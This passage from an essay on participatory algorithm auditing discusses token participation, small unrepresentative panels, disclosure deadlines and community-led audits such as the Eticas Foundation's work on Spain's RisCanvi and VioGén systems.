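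Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, conclude that most participatory AI projects end up performative, because people comment on details after others have made the main decisions. The survey by Kallina and colleagues fits this description, as respondents mostly involved outsiders by having them test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with users or affected people. Consulting people early is not enough either. Amsterdam listed Smart Check as an example of citizen participation, although the city's council of welfare recipients had asked it to stop the project.

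One reply is to give participants power over the scope of the audit, including the right to ask whether the system should exist. A practitioner in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* thought users would raise this question only if they had more freedom than a company's own tests allow. Another reply is to require the organisation to answer each finding by a set date, with either a fix or a published reason for refusing. Such a rule would not have let Amsterdam's council veto Smart Check, but it would have required the city to publish the objection next to its answer.

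The study of practitioners suggests adopting the disclosure deadlines used in computer security. Participants could publish a finding if the company had not dealt with it by the deadline, so the company's fear of publicity would give it a reason to act.

There is little evidence on how well either reply works. Mushkani (2026) collected 131 participatory AI projects in *Voices in the Loop* and classed only six as participatory audits, compared with 39 as community-led and 22 as participatory governance. The collection relies on published material, mostly in English, so it will have missed some projects. Mushkani recommends that every project record which decisions participants influenced and how, which would at least make token participation easier to spot.

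Legal pressure may help get affected people involved. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 17% of respondents in regulated industries involved affected non-users, compared with 5% in unregulated ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the survey's many group comparisons. Respondents in regulated industries were clearly more likely to involve their own lawyers, which suggests that a general duty to comply mainly increases the involvement of lawyers. A law meant to involve affected people would probably have to require it explicitly.

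### A few voices for a whole community

Companies may treat the five participants on a panel as if they spoke for everyone like them. This is much riskier when a company concludes that a program is acceptable because nobody on the panel complained than when a participant finds a fault. If one blind applicant shows that a hiring program rejects anyone who uses a screen reader, the fault is real even if that applicant is unusual.

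Suppose the program harms one in ten disabled applicants. If the company picks five of them at random for a panel, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the program has harmed none of the five. With 30 applicants, the chance falls to 4%. Real panels are rarely random, and people who had a bad experience may be more eager to join or too discouraged to.

Companies can reduce the problem by recruiting through several organisations, changing panel members from time to time, and publishing how they found participants and who declined. Kim and colleagues found that many projects did not document their recruitment well enough for readers to judge it. Larger and more varied panels should find more harms but also cost more, so a company might reasonably run a small panel first and then survey a random sample about what the panel finds.

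### Community-led audits

The Eticas Foundation tries to answer all three objections by involving communities from the start. Auditors and community members choose a system, study its effects, check what data they can legally obtain, bring in other groups and design the tests together. They then collect and analyse the data and write recommendations. The foundation advises them to plan early how the community will use the results, for example in court or in a campaign for a new law. This process gives community members power over the audit's scope and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

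How much a community leads an audit depends on the method. People can help design experiments or donate their own data, but the foundation's own guide describes community members as advisers and observers when auditors inspect code or scrape data from websites. Partner organisations may also do much of the leading. Iridia identified people to interview for the RisCanvi audit, built trust and helped conduct the interviews, so its view of the prison system probably influenced what the auditors heard.

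The interviews still revealed things that risk scores alone could not have shown. Prisoners knew less about RisCanvi than anyone else involved, although it directly affected their lives. Prison staff did not feel able to contradict it. According to the Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice*, staff changed the program's results in fewer than 5% of cases. The interviews make it more likely that staff deferred to the program than that they usually agreed with it.

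It is harder to show that such audits change anything. The Eticas Foundation and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, also audited VioGén, which Spanish police use to identify women at risk of further domestic violence. In a statement on the audit published by Eticas, the network says the work contributed to an updated system, VioGén 2, and was instrumental in saving women's lives. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul after officials faced questions about how well the program worked. The audit may have prompted some of those questions. But the network was a partner in the audit, and it gives no figures for lives saved. An independent evaluation would have to establish which changes the government made because of the audit, and whether fewer women suffered repeat attacks afterwards.
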